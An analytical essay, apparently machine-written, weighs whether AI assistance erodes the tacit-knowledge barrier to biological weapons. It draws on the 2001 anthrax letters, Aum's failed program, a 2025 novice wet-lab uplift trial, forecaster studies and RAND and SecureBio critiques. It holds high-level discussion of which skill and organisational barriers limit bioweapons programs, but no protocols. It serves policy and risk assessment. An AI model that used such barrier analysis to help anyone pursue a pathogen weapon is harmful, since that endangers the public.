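A few weeks after September 11, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters included the phrase "Death to America." According to a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, the letters strongly influenced President George W. Bush and his advisers, to whom terrorists appeared to be using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist who worked on defenses against anthrax, had sent the letters and acted alone.

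Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no jury weighed the evidence. Harris (2008), in *The Killers in the Lab*, relied on a genetic analysis that tied the powder to Fort Detrick, the Army biodefense center in Maryland where Ivins worked. A scientific review panel later found that the science alone could not settle the case. According to the archived Wikipedia article *2001 anthrax attacks*, the FBI replied that it had reached its conclusion from a combination of factors. The government paid $2.5 million to settle lawsuits by the widow of the first victim, without admitting liability.

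The letters killed five people, too few for a mass-casualty attack, and NTI, a nonproliferation organization, wrote that they did not appear designed to be one. Adalja expected readers to cite the letters against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and replied that her book is about large-scale use. That is a fair defense of the book, but the letters still matter to her wider argument because, unlike Aum's anthrax, they killed people.

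If the FBI was right about Ivins, the main difference was probably who did the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that any assessment should begin with what people already know. Novices may never learn enough, a civilian biologist starts with more knowledge but may still need years, and a former weapons scientist might recover old skills more easily. Ivins does not fit neatly into any of these groups, but he had spent years working with anthrax at the site that had once been the center of the American weapons program. She would expect someone like that to get further than Aum's virologist.

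Her argument about organizations fits him less well. An insider can avoid much of the isolation she blames for ruining secret programs. He has colleagues, equipment and a lawful reason to be in the laboratory, and he has to hide only his intentions. Harris was quick to warn that the U.S. biodefense program, on which the government had spent more than $20 billion since 2001, risked creating the threat it was meant to fight.

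Much of this depends on the FBI having found the right man. If the sender had no such training, the letters would be the strongest evidence against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of skill. But the panel's doubts were about how much the science could prove, and they give no reason to think an amateur was responsible.

### Groups with other priorities

Few armed groups have an insider or Aum's money, and many may not want a biological weapon very much. Egert suggested that when Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies her framework to groups such as Islamic State, she leaves out the need for a dependable supply of electricity over several years and the way such groups weigh effort against reward. Islamic State controlled the Mosul Dam in Iraq in 2014, and Egert asked why it would spend years on a weapon that might never work when it could blow up a dam whenever it chose and post the video to attract recruits.

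If Egert is right, biological attacks are rare partly because groups chose other weapons, so not all of that rarity is evidence that groups tried and found the work too hard. The choice may itself reflect the difficulty, since explosives look better when biological weapons are unreliable. Al-Qaeda's behavior fits Egert's point. Bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, but his organization set aside only a few thousand dollars for biological weapons. Harmouch cites more recent al-Qaeda writings as proof that the ambition survives, including a book released in 2022 that urged jihadists to put money into weapons research. These writings are evidence of what al-Qaeda's leaders want, but they don't show that the leaders have been willing to pay for it.

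In her reply to Egert's suggestion, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley noted that power cuts were common in the Soviet Union too, but agreed that groups at war or on the run may face obstacles her book does not cover. She also conceded how much Aum had resembled a state. The concession does little to weaken her main conclusion, because a hunted group with fewer resources should find the work harder than Aum did. But Aum is the only non-state program she studied closely, so she has to extrapolate from it and four governments to insurgent armies, small cells and lone scientists.

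## What the failed programs imply about help from AI

Seiichi Endo, the virologist who ran Aum's biological program, had nobody to teach him how to work with bacteria. Today he could ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sandbrink (2023) suggested that such models might remove some barriers that past biological weapons programs faced. The Belfer Center at Harvard goes further, writing that AI tools can substitute for tacit knowledge that people once needed decades to acquire. If that is right, Aum's failure is a poor basis for predicting whether another group would succeed.

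Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI will make expertise unnecessary. She sees it as the latest in a series of inventions, after DNA synthesis and CRISPR, that commentators have expected to do so.

### Her view of AI

She discussed AI on the podcast Hear This Idea, in an interview that George Mason University publicized in January 2024. She mainly argued that nobody can judge a tool apart from the person using it. The internet had made papers and protocols easier to find, she said, but it conveyed only explicit knowledge, and she expected much the same of chatbots. She mentioned drug designers whose AI system had produced tens of thousands of molecules that might serve as chemical weapons when they asked it to. She objected that they had not made any of them, and that anyone in the pharmaceutical industry knows how far an idea on paper is from a drug.

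Even good information has to be checked. When the spy Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American atomic bomb to Moscow, Soviet physicists dropped their own design to save time. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, they then had to redo the calculations and laboratory work they had hoped to skip.

According to the university's notice, AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was more careful in the interview, saying she could not rule out that somebody would use AI to produce a biological weapon. She also complained that people jump from zero to 100 with every new technology. She wanted analysts to ask whether a tool helps by half a percent or by 10 percent, and agreed that 10 percent would be a lot.

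The host asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley whether a device could look at a beginner's cells and tell whether they were healthy. She didn't think so, because the machine would have to contain tacit knowledge. But she had said earlier in the interview that a technology reflects the tacit knowledge of the people who developed it, and it isn't obvious why that knowledge couldn't include the ability to recognize healthy cells. AI developers are now working on something close to the host's example. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test of how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra had improved on an earlier one but still fell short in places. Her doubt about what machines can recognize looks weaker than it did in 2024, although a correct interpretation of a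 failed experiment doesn't give a beginner the manual skill to do it better.

Her fullest statement on AI is a 2026 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that people without enough skill cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even with flawless instructions they would have to adapt the work to local conditions. She allows that AI may help experts troubleshoot experiments, though they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory.

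She also accuses analysts of looking only at how AI might help design an agent and ignoring the later stages. This criticism follows from her definition of a working weapon, and people who worry about smaller attacks will find it less reassuring.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of whether AI gives beginners practical skill took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other resources would give them. The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,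 without the companies' usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and harmless materials, but no teacher.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks. So did five of the 76 without it.

The difference is far too small to mean anything, and the other results slightly favor the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after they had the main result, so it deserves less weight. They also calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

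So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but poor evidence against a modest one. Some of its details fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if beginners need to watch somebody do the work. Hong and colleagues could check whether using the models more went with better results on only one task, and on that task it did not.

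Another result fits her argument less well. One of the core tasks was supposed to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the group without AI managed it in eight weeks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had told Hear This Idea that such skills take months to learn alongside someone who has them. She could correctly answer that learning one technique in a well-stocked laboratory is far from building a weapon, but beginners learned the skill more easily than she would have predicted.

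The trial surprised most experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5 percent did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast that 30 percent of novices would succeed even without AI, more than four times the real rate. The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking may be partly chance, but the virologists' mistake resembles that of the Russian veteran who at first thought an anthrax weapon easy to make.

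Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them bad advice. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about users who cannot judge what they are told. But it also means that some of the novices' trouble lay in explicit rather than tacit knowledge. Developers can improve the explicit knowledge, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Only another trial can show whether better advice would have led to better work at the bench. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030.

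Neither figure is much evidence about a trained scientist such as Endo. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors pointed out that the trial covered only novices and called for work to begin on studies of experts. Experts are harder to study because they are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates on written plans. Those with access to its models scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The test involved no laboratory work, so experts' use of AI in the laboratory remains the least studied, even though they are the people Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect to get furthest.

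### Know-how in writing

The models have done far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of the virologists who took the test, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialties.

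Passing a written test is different from doing laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an accuracy of 21.1 percent for the experts, who are working virologists, on the part of the test without images. If they get about four in five questions wrong and still run successful experiments, much of what makes them good at their jobs must lie outside the test.

Still, the test counts against the view that troubleshooting know-how cannot be put into words, because virologists wrote the questions and answers, and the models learned to answer them from data. In the Georgetown article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can become explicit, but argues that analysts are wrong to treat all of it as laboratory tips, since some of it is unconscious or belongs to a whole team.

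This distinction is reasonable, and she drew parts of it long before chatbots existed. But if every skill that a model turns out to have is reclassified as the kind that could be written down, no test result could count against her. Her argument would be stronger if she named in advance a laboratory skill that she thinks people cannot learn from a model, so that a trial could test her claim.

In December 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the most direct challenge to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. They also point to a Norwegian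 ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb without formal scientific training.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can accept the Norwegian case without giving up much of her argument about living organisms, because the Norwegian made explosives and Aum's chemists also succeeded where its biologists failed. Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' guidance but not what a beginner could do with it. Hong and colleagues gave beginners newer models and found no clear gain in completed work. The RAND paper is stronger on the general danger of relying on a barrier that nobody has measured.

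Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a similar point from experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. They disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly because they are asking how little a person would need to do harm, while she asks what it takes to produce a weapon that can kill on a large scale. But experts also use "foundational" for skills they learned long ago, and most of the novices in the 2025 trial could not finish the core tasks.

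### Colleagues and bad managers

Skill is only part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation. There is much less evidence on whether AI could replace the members of a team or make up for bad management.

The 2025 trial does not establish whether a model can replace colleagues. Its participants worked alone, but the organizers had already bought the materials, set up the laboratory, and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether anyone could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

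Automation bears on the question more directly because it reduces the practical skill a user needs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments. The laboratory still relied on the expertise of people the user never had to meet, who built and configured it, kept it supplied and stepped in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that the work does not establish that novices could do anything dangerous with it. A scientist with access to such a laboratory benefits from this arrangement, but a secret group would have to build its own laboratory or use somebody else's, and the owners might notice.

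In a secret program that keeps its teams apart, an AI model could make up for some of the missing conversation between them, but it would not have access to what the other teams had recently learned.

No trial has tested whether AI helps a badly run group, and an ethical one is hard to imagine. Aum's history gives some reason to doubt that it would, since better technical advice would not have changed what Asahara rewarded. If anything, people who fear their leader might use AI to write more convincing reports.

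The more serious possibility is that AI could let someone do without an organization. A person working alone has no loyalists to promote and no colleagues to hide the work from, so most of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says about secrecy would not apply. The Norwegian bomber took a long project through several stages by himself, although his weapon was chemical. She would reply that one person cannot hold all the kinds of knowledge a biological weapon needs. That seems right for every program she has studied, but none of them had AI, and the trials have not tested her claim.

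### Acting before the evidence is in

AI companies are acting before the argument is settled. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report in September that technology firms were scrambling to reduce the danger. A month later Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, wrote that Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases are evidence that some people ask for such help, but not that the answers would have been useful to them, and hiding one's country does not prove an intent to kill.

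An isolated weapons maker who asks a company's model for advice also takes on a new risk of discovery, because the exchange leaves a record that the company can read. A model running on the user's own computers would not create that risk.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments should wait for evidence before regulating AI. In the Georgetown article she asks for studies of what working scientists can actually do with it and where they get stuck. In the meantime she would strengthen export controls, which force secret programs to piece together equipment that may not fit, and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. METR's commentary agrees that evidence is needed but argues that work on safeguards should begin before it is available. Safeguards take months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial has found a large effect will be late.

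How much harm being late would do depends on numbers that nobody knows well. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make complex pathogens by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The 2025 trial found no such gain but does not quite rule one out. At the top of its margin of error, about 17 percent of the AI group would have completed the core tasks, against 6.6 percent of the others. Those tasks were easier than making a complex pathogen, and GovAI's estimate also assumes a good deal about how a laboratory result would lead to an epidemic, which is where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees most of the difficulty.

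Parry and colleagues found that learning the trial's results only slightly lowered forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters raised it to 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that experts still cannot agree, partly because no AI-enabled attack has happened.

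Kathleen Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's partner on the oral history, has long argued that analysts should find out how scientists do the work before deciding how dangerous it is. She visited the laboratories behind several experiments that had caused alarm in the early 2000s. In one case, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea, a researcher from Belgium had spent about a year in New York learning a single step, mastered it there, and then could not repeat it at home. Vogel also sat on the advisory board of the 2025 trial, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

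In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Vogel calls AI-assisted biological weapons a possible but distant concern. She is more interested in how AI could help people detect hidden biological weapons programs by searching publications, purchase records and satellite images. She wants human analysts to work alongside it because it is of little use for judging tacit skill and has limited ability to infer intent.
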